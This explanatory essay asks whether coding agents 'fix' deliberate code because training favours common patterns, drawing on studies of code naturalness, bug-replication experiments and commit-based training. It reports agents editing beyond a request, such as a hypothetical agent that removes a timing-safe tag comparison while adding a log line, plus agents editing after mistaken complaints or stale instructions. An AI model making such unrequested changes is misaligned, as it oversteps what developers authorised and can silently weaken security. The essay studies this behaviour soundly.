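# Do coding agents "fix" deliberate code because their training favours common patterns?

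## The claim and the terms it uses

A coding agent is a language model, trained on source code as well as text, that carries out tasks in a software project by reading and editing files and running commands. Some programmers who use these agents complain that they rewrite code that looks wrong but is right. The code was written in an unusual way for a reason, and the agent changes it to the usual way while working on something else. One explanation is that the usual way appeared far more often in the model's training data, so the model treats the unusual way as a mistake.

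### A comparison that must not stop early

Suppose a web service accepts messages that carry a 32-byte tag, computed from the message and a secret key. The service computes the tag for itself and compares the two with this function:

```python
def same_tag(a, b):
    if len(a) != len(b):
        return False
    diff = 0
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        diff |= x ^ y
    return diff == 0
```

The expression `x ^ y` is zero only when the two bytes are equal. `diff` keeps every nonzero bit, and the loop runs to the end whatever the bytes are. Most programmers would write `return a == b`, or a loop that returns `False` at the first mismatch. All these versions give the same answer for every pair of tags, but they take different amounts of time. With the early exit, a tag whose first byte is wrong fails slightly sooner than one whose first byte is right, so a forger who can time the replies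 can work out the tag byte by byte. That takes at most 256 tries for each of 32 positions, or 8,192 in all, although in practice network noise forces repeated measurements and raises the total. A forger guessing blindly would face 256 to the power of 32 possible tags.

The longer comparison is thus a deliberate construct, meaning code that looks odd or wrong but has a reason behind it. The documentation of Python's *hmac* module recommends a ready-made function of this kind, `compare_digest`, over `==` for checking tags because it avoids "content-based short circuiting behaviour". The documentation also notes that the timing may still reveal a difference in length, though not the values.

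Suppose a developer asks an agent to log every rejected message. The agent adds the log line and also replaces the body of `same_tag` with `return a == b`. The tests, which compare one matching pair and a few that differ, all pass. A reviewer sees a shorter, cleaner function, but it no longer protects against timing attacks.

Adding ordinary tests would not have helped. *Differential fuzzing* runs the old and new versions of a program on many generated inputs and compares the results. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) used it to check model-written rewrites and found that roughly a fifth to a third of them, depending on the model, changed what the program does. This method would miss the change to `same_tag`, because the new version returns the same result as the old one on every input.

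Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, do similar damage without any training on popular code. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) examined the compiled form of eight cryptographic libraries and found that compilers had turned protective arithmetic back into steps that depend on the secret. A compiler preserves a program's results but not necessarily its timing. The loss of the protection is therefore little evidence of its cause. An agent might replace the loop because its training favours common code, or because nothing in its task made timing matter.

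### How a model learns and how an agent edits

Training has two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) across a very large collection of text and code. Patterns that appear often in that collection strongly affect the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, said that this knowledge is like a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, whereas text given to the model as input is more like working memory. When a coding agent opens a file, the file's contents become part of that working memory.

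The history of public code includes *bug-fix commits*, which are recorded changes that replace faulty code with corrected code. A model trained on these commits is exposed to the code before and after each change. The commits cover only code that somebody decided to change, so they don't include deliberate code that everyone rightly left alone.

*Post-training* comes later and shapes how the model acts on requests. Developers first train the model on example conversations, then often use reinforcement learning. As Karpathy describes it, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks which ones succeeded, and training makes every token of the successful attempts more likely, including those in wrong turns. For programming tasks, the checker is often a test suite. If the reward depends only on passing tests, not on how much code changed (a *correctness-only reward*), an attempt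 that only adds the log line gets the same score as one that also removes the timing protection.

A coding agent reads a file into its context, the text that the model can see, and then produces an edit. It may specify a short passage and its replacement, or rewrite a whole function or file. In both cases the model generates the new text token by token, including any lines that are supposed to stay the same, so a longer replacement gives it more chances to alter a line it had no reason to change. The surrounding software puts the text into the file, and the agent may run the tests. The result is a patch, a list of lines removed and added.

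### Overcorrection and over-editing

Two terms for unwanted changes overlap, and the claim concerns only one of them.

*Overcorrection* is changing a deliberate construct, or other correct code, after mistaking it for an error. The term comes from work on code review. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, use it for cases where a model reads a requirement and a program that satisfies it, then judges the program faulty. An agent can also act on that judgement by changing the code.

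*Over-editing* is changing more code than the task needs. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) applies the term only to repairs that work, and measures them against the *minimal patch*, the smallest known change that completes the task. For deliberate code, it is more useful to also include changes that break something, because the harm is often to a property that no test covers.

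An agent that repairs one line and adds sixty lines of input checks has over-edited, but it may not have mistaken anything for an error. An agent told to find and fix whatever is wrong in a file may overcorrect by changing just one correct line. The rewritten `same_tag` is over-editing because the developer asked only for a log line. Whether it is also overcorrection depends on why the agent rewrote it, which the patch does not show. Counting changed lines can therefore establish over-editing without testing the claim about training data.

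### Three links

In the same interview, Karpathy made the claim from his own experience. He had written nanochat, a small ChatGPT clone of about 8,000 lines, and found coding models of little help with it. He said they kept misreading his code because they had "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things on the Internet". His example was the step that combines the training results from eight processors. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a standard component for this. Karpathy had deliberately written his own routine instead, but the models kept suggesting the standard component.

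This is one programmer's recollection, with no record of how the same models treated more ordinary code. It is also a year old. Three months later Karpathy was doing 80 percent of his programming through agents, as The Decoder reported in *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, though he still faulted them for building on wrong assumptions without checking. What makes the anecdote useful is that it names a cause, and the cause comes apart into pieces that evidence can reach separately:

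1. Code models carry a *frequency prior*: a tendency to favour what was common in their training data, before they weigh the code in front of them.
2. When a model edits a file, this prior outweighs the evidence in the file that the unusual code is intentional.
3. Post-training strengthens the effect.

The easiest part of the claim to believe is that models have a prior towards common patterns, which shows most plainly when they write code from scratch. When asked for the AES cipher in *ZeroLeak* (2023), GPT-4 produced a table-based design already known to leak secrets through its memory accesses. It repaired most of the leaks after an analysis tool pointed them out, so it could write the protected form but did not do so by default. That fits a frequency prior, although a single case cannot show that frequency was the reason. It also does not show what GPT-4 would have done with a file that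 already contained the protected form.

It is a stronger claim to say that the prior outweighs the file, and there is a fair reason to doubt it. If Karpathy's comparison with memory is right, text in the context should count for more than vague recall from the weights. If a function is called `constant_time_compare` and has a comment on timing attacks above its loop, a model that still removes the loop is overriding evidence in the file. Removing the loop only when the name and comment are missing is more forgivable, and many human programmers would do the same. Testing the claim therefore requires measuring how much evidence the file contained, as well as counting how often the model removed the construct.

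Post-training could strengthen the effect in at least two ways. A reward based only on correctness does not penalise needless changes, and the training tasks may nearly always call for a change. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) found that agents often edit code in response to reports of bugs that somebody has already fixed, and they suspect the second cause. But a habit of making needless edits would affect common and rare code alike. It supports the claim only if the additional edits fall disproportionately on unusual constructs. If they do not, the complaint about agents is justified, but the explanation that their training favours common patterns is wrong.

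No study appears to have tested the three links together. One link can also be true when another is false. A model may have a strong prior and still follow the file, or it may override the file even though post-training did not make it more likely to do so.

### Rival explanations

One comparison would largely distinguish the claim from its rivals. The same agent gets the same request for two pieces of correct code that do the same job, match in length and difficulty, and differ only in how common they are. If the claim is right, the agent should change the rare piece more often, and change it toward the common one. If frequency plays no part, it should change both equally often. Each of the five rivals below also suggests a narrower check.

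**The prompt implies that something is broken.** A request to fix a bug is evidence that one exists, so a model that finds none may pick whatever looks odd. Jin and Chen found that models wrongly faulted code more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a correction. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents edited source files after more than half of the mistaken complaints they received. One can test this explanation by keeping the code the same and replacing the bug report with a neutral task, such as adding a log line. If the agent then leaves the deliberate construct alone, the prompt was responsible. If the agent still removes it, as in the running example, the prompt explains little of the behaviour.

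**The model misunderstands the code.** It may not work out what the loop is for. Asking it about the function separately can test this. If it explains the timing attack correctly but still replaces the loop in a fresh session, misunderstanding is a poor explanation. This explanation overlaps with the claim, however, because Karpathy complained that familiarity with typical code *caused* the misreading. Misunderstanding is a separate explanation only where models misread common code of equal difficulty just as often.

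**Training rewards robust-looking solutions.** Zhu and colleagues describe the default behaviour of the models they tested as closer to delivering a robust solution than to finding the smallest patch. Karpathy complained of both needless error handling and typical patterns, so his account supports both explanations. The direction of the edits helps tell them apart. A preference for robustness should lead models to add checks and fallbacks around all sorts of code, while a frequency prior should lead them to replace the rare form with the common one even where that makes the program weaker. The running example is a useful test because the early exit removes a safeguard and shortens the function.

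**Rewriting a whole function loses details.** A model that regenerates forty lines to change one may drop something by accident. One test is to restrict the agent to replacing named lines and see whether deliberate constructs elsewhere in the function survive. The direction of the errors also matters. Purely accidental errors should not favour common forms over rare ones. If most errors do replace rare forms with common ones, the two explanations are compatible, because rewriting creates the opportunity for a change and the frequency prior determines its direction.

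A request can be ambiguous. A developer who asks "why is this slow?" wants a diagnosis, and *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) treats rewriting the code in response as exceeding what the developer authorised. Written instructions can also conflict with the code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the agent Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file in a quarter of its runs, and adding one sentence stopped the rewrites.

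The obvious check is to add a *preservation instruction*, a sentence in the prompt that asks the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. If the model then makes fewer edits, the reason is still unclear, because the instruction may have clarified what the developer wanted or counteracted a prior that is still there. The remaining edits are better evidence. If they cluster on rare constructs, ambiguity alone cannot explain them, whereas an even spread across common and rare code would show no visible effect of frequency.

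## Why a model trained on common code might distrust rare code

Researchers were finding bugs by treating rare code as suspect long before language models could write programs. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001) looked for bugs in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems. Nobody had written down most of the rules the code had to follow, so the researchers inferred them from what programmers usually did. If a call to one function follows a call to another in 999 places out of 1,000, the pairing is probably a rule and the one exception is probably a mistake.

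### Rare code as a sign of error

To rank the exceptions, they used a standard test statistic:

`z = (e/n − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)`

Here `n` is the number of places where a rule could apply and `e` is the number that follow it. The 0.9 is an assumed baseline rate of conformity, not the probability that an exception is a bug. A rule that holds in 9 out of 10 places scores 0, one that holds in 99 out of 100 scores 3, and one that holds in 999 out of 1,000 scores about 10.4. A lone exception therefore looks more suspicious when more examples follow the rule.

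One of their checkers looked for calls whose result programmers normally test for failure, and flagged the places where they hadn't. On Linux it led the researchers to 154 real errors and 16 false alarms. On OpenBSD, an older version of the tool led them to 41 real errors and 21 false alarms. That is a good success rate for a tool given no prior information about either operating system, but people had filtered the results. The researchers read the reports from the top of the ranking, stopped when false alarms became too frequent, and then sent most of the bugs to the developers. A coding agent that edits code as soon as something looks odd does so without either of these human checks.

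One false alarm from the same checker shows how the method fails on a deliberate construct. Most functions that reserve memory signal failure by returning a null pointer, an address that means "nothing here". The Linux function `seg_alloc` instead returned an error code in the form of an address, and callers had to test for it with a special routine, `IS_ERR`. One caller did so, and the checker flagged it for lacking the usual null test. Another caller used the null test, which could not detect the failure, so the kernel would have written to an invalid address and corrupted memory. An agent that "corrected" the first caller to match the usual pattern would have introduced the same bug there.

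The researchers then wrote a second checker, which compared each call only with other calls to the same function. If even one caller tested the result with `IS_ERR`, the checker flagged every caller that didn't, regardless of how common either test was in the rest of the kernel. Across 295 call sites, it found five errors and raised six false alarms.

Some kernel routines may safely use addresses that would be dangerous elsewhere, and programmers gave the flag that controls this names such as `from_user`. Engler and colleagues treated those names as evidence of intent and used them to suppress warnings. A function name like `constant_time_compare` gives a coding agent similar evidence.

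### Surprise, measured in bits

Engler's checkers needed a template for each kind of rule. A language model needs none, because it assigns a probability to every token, and an improbable token is a surprising one. The usual measure is *cross-entropy*, often shortened to entropy, which averages the surprise over a passage of N tokens:

`H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(token | the tokens before it)`

A token with a probability of 1/2 contributes 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 contributes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 contributes 10 bits.

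*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) used this measure to show that real code is much more repetitive than English prose. It used *n-gram models*, which predict each token from the few before it, based on how often each sequence occurred in the training text. As the models used more preceding tokens, the figure for English fell from about 10 bits per token to just under 8. For Java, it fell below 2 bits in some projects, which corresponds to a typical probability of better than one in four for each token.

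Some of that repetition is specific to each project. When Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one Java project and tested it on nine others, the entropy was always higher than on unseen parts of the same project. Entropy was also higher across types of application in the Ubuntu collection, typically 5 to 5.5 bits compared with 3 to 4.5 within a type. A line that is routine in its own project can therefore be improbable to a model trained on other projects. Karpathy's custom routine for combining results from eight processors would be an example.

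None of this shows that surprising code is worse. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) tested directly whether it is in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*. From ten Java projects, they took 8,296 commits whose messages contained words such as "bug", "fix" or "error". They labelled the deleted lines buggy and the added lines fixed. For each file, they trained a model on other files in the same project and measured the entropy of every line. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals.

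| Most lines deleted per file | Buggy lines above other lines | Drop after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 to 1.80 bits | 1.52 to 1.62 bits |
| 5 | 1.41 to 1.48 bits | 1.19 to 1.26 bits |
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.84 bits | 0.53 to 0.58 bits |

A gap of 1.7 bits means the average token is about a third as probable. The gap shrinks for larger fixes, perhaps because these also delete ordinary lines that had little to do with the bug. In one small fix, a programmer had set a variable to null where the rest of the file created an empty token object. The faulty line scored 6.07 bits and its replacement 1.95. The fix made the code both correct and more conventional, and the claim about coding agents depends on this pattern.

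Entropy did not always separate faulty lines from correct ones. In one case, a programmer had copied a line that used `maxChunkSize` and forgotten to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The faulty line was familiar, so it scored low, and the correction raised its entropy by 5.75 bits. In another, a correct line that used a newly introduced logger scored high only because nothing like it had appeared before.

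The average difference is also weak evidence that any one surprising line is a bug, because bugs are rare. Ray and colleagues compared 88,058 buggy lines with 58.4 million unchanged ones, or about 1 in 660. When they ranked lines by entropy alone and inspected the top 5 percent, they did only 17 percent better than a random search. After they adjusted for the type of statement and how often that type had contained bugs, they did a little over twice as well as random, which suggests that perhaps one highly ranked line in 300 was part of a bug. This figure is rough, because the study counted lines several times if they survived for years, and some bugs were still undiscovered. Correcting for both would raise the share, but seems unlikely to bring it to half. Five years later, *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020) still described it as largely unknown whether entropy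 finds faulty lines better than a model built to predict them.

The model that Ray and colleagues used also offers a simple picture of how a file can outweigh a prior. It mixes two estimates for each token, one from the whole training collection and one from the file at hand:

`P = γ/(γ + k) × P_collection + k/(γ + k) × P_file`

The count `k` is how often the preceding tokens have occurred in the file, and `γ` is a constant. If `γ` were 1 and those tokens had occurred nine times, the file's own patterns would get 90 percent of the weight. If the tokens appeared nowhere else in the file, the collection would get all the weight. This is likely for the timing-safe loop in `same_tag`, since a project needs to write such a function only once.

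Modern code models can use more context than n-gram models, such as a function's name or a comment twenty lines earlier. In pretraining they also see cryptographic libraries, where the slow comparison is expected. A construct that is rare overall may therefore be quite probable in a function with a fitting name. The n-gram studies support part of the first link in the claim, because they show that rarity is some evidence of a bug and a model could learn this from public code. They don't show that today's models give that evidence too much weight.

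### What bug-fix commits leave out

Training on commits might teach a model to overestimate how often unusual code is a bug. A commit is a convenient training example because its message resembles an instruction to make the change. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) assembled CommitPack, 4 terabytes of single-file commits from GitHub in 350 programming languages. They then filtered it down to CommitPackFT, 2 gigabytes of commits whose messages open with an imperative verb such as "Verify". GPT-4 classified about a fifth of the Python examples in CommitPackFT as bug fixes.

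In *Can It Edit?*, Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023) filtered the Python part further, from 56,025 commits to 22,602, and named the result EditPackFT. They removed examples whose code did not change, whose new code contained the words TODO, FIXME or BUG, or that Python could not parse.

Dropping unchanged examples is sensible for teaching a model to edit, and it probably discarded few useful examples of leaving code alone, because most of those are never recorded. A reviewer who stops at the loop in `same_tag`, works out why it never exits early, and moves on leaves no trace in the project's history, but if the same reviewer finds a loop that runs too long by mistake, the correction becomes a commit. So when a reviewer notices an odd line, the history usually records it only if the line was wrong. A model that learned from these records alone would overestimate how often an odd line needs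 changing.

Mislabelled changes also make a model more likely to distrust rare code. Ray and colleagues point out that programmers often combine a bug fix with refactoring or reformatting in one commit, so some of the high-entropy lines that these commits delete were never faulty. The training data still records their deletion under a commit message containing "fix".

This selection argument is an inference from how commits are made. No study appears to have tested it by training one model on ordinary commits and another on the same commits plus examples of odd code that was right to keep, then comparing how the two treat deliberate code. That experiment would answer much of the question.

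EditPackFT has no examples where the right response is to change nothing, but it still gives a model practice in leaving some code alone. Its average code segment is 29 lines long, and the average change has an edit distance (the number of characters inserted, deleted or substituted) of 197 characters. Cassano and colleagues trained their model to produce the entire new segment, so it had to reproduce the unchanged lines around each edit, including any odd ones.

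The available measurements suggest that training on commits, if anything, reduces needless changes. Cassano and colleagues looked at edits that passed the tests and scored them by how many changed lines the tests never ran, assuming such lines were unnecessary. Training a DeepSeekCoder model with 6.7 billion weights on commits lowered that score from 1.01 to 0.36 when the instructions were detailed, and from 1.25 to 0.32 when they were brief. These estimates are very uncertain, and the first drop could easily be chance because it is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The measure would also miss the damage to `same_tag`, because the tests do run the new line `return a == b`.

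*OctoPack* contains similar evidence. Muennighoff and colleagues trained StarCoder on 5,000 commits together with ordinary dialogues, and its success rate at repairing small Python bugs rose from 8.7 to 30.4 percent. They concluded that the commits had "likely taught" it to make small, targeted changes. Other models commonly failed by returning the buggy function untouched, which is the opposite of overcorrection. But the researchers had inserted a bug into every function in that benchmark, so the results cannot show what any of the models would do to an odd but correct function.

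How far this applies to current agents depends on what their models were trained on, and the public record is thin and old. StarCoder was trained on commits in 2023. A year later, StarCoder2 was trained instead on pull requests (proposed changes, with the discussion around them) and issue reports. On the benchmark in *Can It Edit?*, StarCoder2 edited code better than StarCoder at the same size, which Cassano and colleagues attribute to its longer training and newer design rather than the change of data. The discussions might offset part of the selection effect, since reviewers sometimes explain in them why an odd line should stay. The instruction data for DeepSeekCoder's instruction-following version is undisclosed. So even if the argument about commits is sound, it may explain little about a given agent in 2026.

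### How much doubt is reasonable

Suspicion of odd code can be sensible on average and still lead an agent to change deliberate code. If, hypothetically, 900 of 1,000 odd-looking lines were errors and 100 were deliberate, an agent that changed them all would be right nine times out of ten, but all 100 of its mistakes would be changes to deliberate code.

Context can lower the probability that a rare line is an error. If a comment or a telling name accompanies 60 of the 100 deliberate lines but only 18 of the 900 errors, then 18 of the 78 lines with such context are errors, or 23 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The context is 30 times as common among the deliberate lines (60 percent against 2), so the odds of an error fall from 9 to 1 to 0.3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.3/1.3. The agent should leave such a line alone unless it has further evidence of an error.

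If a model instead gives the same comment or name a weight of only 3 to 1, the odds of an error are 9/3, or 3 to 1, and an error appears 75 percent likely. A model that edits whenever an error seems more likely than not will then remove the construct. The second link of the claim is therefore that the model gives too little weight to evidence in the file, even though its starting suspicion may be reasonable.

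The starting odds could also be wrong. The Linux checker's 154 errors to 16 false alarms are roughly 9 to 1, but they concern violations of one specific kind of rule, and people had picked the most promising reports. For a line that is merely surprising, the counts from Ray and colleagues suggest odds nearer 1 to 300. At those odds, an agent should leave the line alone even if it has no comment. A request to fix a bug raises the odds again, possibly by a lot, so the wording of the prompt is a serious rival explanation.

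If the selection argument is right, training on commit data could make a model overestimate the starting odds that an unusual line is wrong, because the unusual lines that people changed were mostly mistakes. The model could also give context too little weight. People seldom change deliberate lines that are well explained, so the model gets little training in treating an explanation as a reason to leave a line alone.

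### What copying can lose

An agent can also damage rare code without judging it. Suppose an agent rewrites a whole file to add one log line, and the file contains a deliberate construct 40 tokens long, roughly the body of `same_tag`. If the agent copies each token correctly with probability 0.995, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 survive is 0.995^40, or about 82 percent. If it rewrites the file five times during a task, the chance falls to 37 percent. For common code that it copies with probability 0.9999 per token, a single rewrite would preserve all 40 tokens 99.6 percent of the time. These numbers are invented too, but they show how a slight preference for common tokens can add up over a long rewrite.

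Independence is the weakest assumption, because the risk is probably concentrated at a few decision points. For example, after the length check in `same_tag`, the model can continue with `diff = 0` or with `return a == b`, and that choice largely determines the lines that follow.

The calculation also depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks something other than its most probable token. Cassano and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the fifth power. If the 0.995 describes the model before that adjustment, odds of 199 to 1 become more than 300 billion to 1, and random slips become extremely rare. Varying the temperature can therefore help show why a construct disappears. If it disappears only at high temperatures, the cause is probably random sampling. If it keeps disappearing at a low temperature, the common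 form has become the model's most probable choice.

Emitting a small diff avoids the accidents because the editing software copies every other line from the old file, so the model never generates the 40 tokens. Some edit formats require the model to quote a little of the old code to mark the place, but if the software requires an exact match, a misquoted token makes the edit fail instead of silently changing the program. Cassano and colleagues, whose models wrote out the entire new segment each time, suggested a list of changes as a way to save tokens, and it would also protect untouched lines. It would not protect a line that the model targets for replacement.

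## Experiments in which models complete code and reproduce known bugs

A model that favours common code should sometimes write a common mistake where the correct line is less usual. Researchers have tested this with bugs that programmers wrote and later fixed. They give a model the file up to the faulty line, ask it to continue, and check whether it writes the old bug, the later fix or something else. Because the prompt leaves out the faulty line, the model has nothing to correct. The results are therefore mainly evidence about the first part of the claim, that models favour common patterns.

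### One wrong statement

Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*. They started from ManySStuBs4J, a collection of 63,923 single-statement bug fixes in 1,000 popular Java projects. They removed duplicates and cases where the fix came with other changes, because those changes might have given the answer away. This left 16,899 bugs. They tested two sizes of Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021 (not the later coding agent of that name), and two open model families, CodeGen and PolyCoder. Each model wrote 64 tokens, and a completion counted only if it contained the whole buggy or fixed statement, ignoring whitespace.

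The larger Codex model, Davinci, reproduced the known bug 4,452 times, almost twice as often as the known fix (2,267 times). In the other 10,180 cases it matched neither. The researchers read a sample of 401 of these and judged about 90 percent to be wrong. Within the CodeGen family, the ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.94 for the smallest model to 1.30 for the largest.

The "twice as often" figure applies only to places where a programmer had already made a mistake. Bugs of this kind occur about once in 1,600 lines, and a model that predicts what programmers typically write will do badly on lines chosen because a programmer got them wrong. Exact matching may also favour bugs slightly, because some fixes add an argument or a condition, and longer statements are harder to reproduce.

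Nobody counted how often each bug and each fix occurred in the training data, so the link to frequency is an inference. Jesse and colleagues did find that Codex gave about the same probability to completions that matched a bug as to those that matched a fix, and a lower probability to completions that matched neither. Codex had apparently learned both kinds of line as normal code. But they compared completions at different places in different files, so the result doesn't show how much more probability Codex gave the bug than the fix at any one place.

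The same study has some evidence on the second link, whether information in the file can outweigh the prior. The researchers used another model to write a comment describing the fixed code and placed it just before the gap. Davinci's fixes rose from 2,267 to 5,149 and its bugs from 4,452 to 5,329, so it wrote almost as many fixes as bugs. However, those comments partly gave away the answer. When the comment described the buggy code instead, Davinci still wrote 71 percent more fixes and 36 percent more bugs than with no comment. The CodeGen and PolyCoder models did worse with these misleading comments. So even in 2023, an explanatory comment could change what a model wrote, though not always for the better.

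### Newer models and other bugs

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, had already run a smaller version of the test on security flaws. They took 153 vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects, removed the vulnerable lines and everything after them, and asked Copilot to continue. It reproduced the vulnerability in about 33 percent of cases and the fix in about 25 percent. It was more likely to reproduce older vulnerabilities and to write the fix for recent ones.

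In the most recent of the experiments, *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects. They kept only the first line that each model wrote and compared it with the old bug and the fix, averaging two measures of textual similarity. They counted a line as identical to a version if it got a perfect score, as unrelated if it scored below 0.4 against both, and otherwise as a match for the version it resembled more.

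On average, each model produced 151 lines that matched or resembled the fix and 149 that matched or resembled the bug. The models did better on ordinary lines of the same type, taken where possible from the same files. GPT-4, for example, reproduced 30 percent of the ordinary lines exactly but wrote the exact fix in 12 percent of the buggy cases.

Guo and colleagues then ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, on the same task. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, on 1,899 cases from ConDefects, a set of faults dating from October 2021 to September 2023. The table shows only exact matches.

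| Bug collection | Model | Cases | Known bug | Known fix | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManySStuBs4J | Codex Davinci | 16,899 | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |
| ManySStuBs4J | CodeGen 350M | 16,899 | 3,709 | 1,911 | 1.94 |
| Defects4J | CodeGen 350M | 546 | 26 | 30 | 0.87 |
| Defects4J | GPT-4o | 546 | 152 | 151 | 1.01 |
| Defects4J | DeepSeek-R1 | 546 | 65 | 76 | 0.86 |
| ConDefects | GPT-4o | 1,899 | 117 | 212 | 0.55 |

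Most of the difference between the 2023 and 2025 ratios in the last column could come from the bugs and the matching method, rather than from progress in the models. Both studies tested a version of CodeGen with 350 million weights, and its ratio was 1.94 on one collection and 0.87 on the other. Newer models tested on other bugs did not repeat the two-to-one result, but they still had a substantial tendency to write the old mistake. The newest model in any of these experiments is DeepSeek-R1, so they don't show how the models behind the agents of late 2026 would do.

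Across the seven models, variable declarations were closer to the fix 109 times and closer to the bug 40 times. Return statements were more often closer to the bug (114 times, against 88 for the fix), as were method calls (21 against 10). The counts for method calls are too small to be strong evidence, and most of GPT-4o's lines were classed as "other".

Random sampling doesn't explain the errors. Guo and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.6, and among GPT-4o's lines that resembled either the buggy or the fixed version, the share closer to the fix stayed between 48 and 57 percent. Choosing the completion most similar to those of the other models didn't help much either, as the share averaged 51 percent. If several models tend to produce the same wrong line, this method will tend to select it.

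### Common and correct

Where these bugs occurred, the line a model rates most probable is often the buggy one a programmer once wrote. A prior that favours common patterns would produce this result. It can also produce the correct line where the common code is correct. An agent that replaces a deliberate construct with its common equivalent would be making the same kind of error as a model that completes a line with a common bug.

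However, the patterns a model favours may depend more on the file than on its training data. In one case from Guo and colleagues, a Java method compares two paths, `p1` and `p2`, and needs an iterator over each. The programmer wrote `p1.getPathIterator(null)` for both, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. There is no reason to think that `p1` is much more common than `p2` in public code. More likely, the model repeated a name that had just appeared, much as a programmer does after copying a line. Such a tendency to repeat could even protect a deliberate construct if the file uses it more than once.

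### A pattern or a remembered file

A model may also reproduce a bug because it has memorised that particular file. Memorising a file does not affect how the model handles code it has never seen, such as a company's private repository. Only a general preference for common patterns would lead an agent to rewrite deliberate code there.

Guo and colleagues treat lines identical to the old bug as a sign of memorisation. On Defects4J, 152 of GPT-4o's 184 buggy lines (83 percent) were exact copies, compared with 15 percent for Gemma-7B. The paper gives an average of 44.44 percent for the seven models, but its counts add up to 415 of 1,043, or 39.8 percent.

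Because code is so predictable, a model's reproducing a line exactly is weak evidence by itself that it memorized the line. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, measured how often models predicted the next five tokens exactly. Even on Java projects from 2024, which the models had probably not seen in training, they did so 47 percent of the time on average. *Reason to Rote* (2025) also cites work in which models completed texts word for word even though those texts were not in their training data.

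On ConDefects, which contains newer bugs than Defects4J, the share of GPT-4o's buggy lines that were exact copies fell from 83 to 21 percent, while Gemma-7B's rose slightly, from 15 to 19 percent. GPT-4o's exact fixes also fell, from 28 to 11 percent of all cases. Both drops would be expected if GPT-4o had memorised parts of Defects4J in their buggy and fixed forms. But the balance between buggy and fixed lines hardly changed, with GPT-4o writing 567 lines closer to the bug and 542 closer to the fix on ConDefects. Memorisation seems to explain why so many of its lines were identical to old bugs, but not why it made mistakes in these places. The two collections contain different kinds of program, so the age of the bugs may not be the only cause of the drop in exact copies.

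Ramos and colleagues provide more direct evidence that some models have memorised Defects4J. They found 80 percent of its repositories in The Stack, a widely used collection of training code. Given the first 11 lines of an excerpt from a fixed file, codegen-multi, an older model with 6 billion weights, reproduced the next dozen lines exactly, including the comments. Across all the fixed files in Defects4J, the model predicted the next five tokens correctly 82 percent of the time. Llama 3.1, trained on far more data, showed much weaker signs of memorisation.

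But they tested only the fixed files, and a model that has memorised the fixed file should write the fix. It could reproduce the bug from memory only if it had learned an older copy. Jesse and colleagues similarly argue that a leaked file would most likely be the corrected one, because programmers had fixed every bug in their set by February 2019, before anyone collected the training data for Codex. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because old versions survive in copies of a project that nobody updates. The bugs that Codex reproduced had also lasted longer, with a median of 265 commits before the fix, compared with 106 for those where Codex wrote the fix. A long-lived bug has more time to spread into copies. It may also have lasted because it looks so normal that nobody noticed it, in which case Codex following a common pattern would explain the match just as well as memorisation.

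*Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against memorisation. The researchers gave eight open code models faulty programs to repair and renamed more and more of the variables. Performance should collapse after small changes if a model has memorised a program, but decline gradually if it has learned a general skill. On a scale where higher scores mean a sharper drop, Defects4J scored 0.2 to 0.4 and the other repair collections 0.5 to 0.8. The researchers suggest that models may have learned general patterns from the Defects4J bugs, but warn that seeing many near-copies of a file could make a memorised answer equally robust. They tested repair rather than completion, and did not test GPT-4o.

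The effects of frequency and memorisation may be hard to separate. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that models were considerably more likely to memorise frequent snippets of code, although they memorised some unique ones too. A bug that appears in 500 copies of one file is frequent in the training data even if no other project contains anything like it. The claim about agents depends on a broader kind of frequency, where many unrelated programs share the same form.

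### When the bug is already in the file

The experiments so far removed the faulty line. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, left it in. They took short Python problems with known solutions, changed one operator to its opposite, and cut the solution off somewhere after the change. One problem asks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero:

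```python
balance = 0
for op in operations:
    balance -= op    # the original has +=
```

The usual next line, `if balance < 0`, now gives wrong answers. The model can still complete the code correctly with `if balance > 0`, because the change only reverses the sign of the balance. To do so, it has to account for the unusual operator and depart from the familiar solution.

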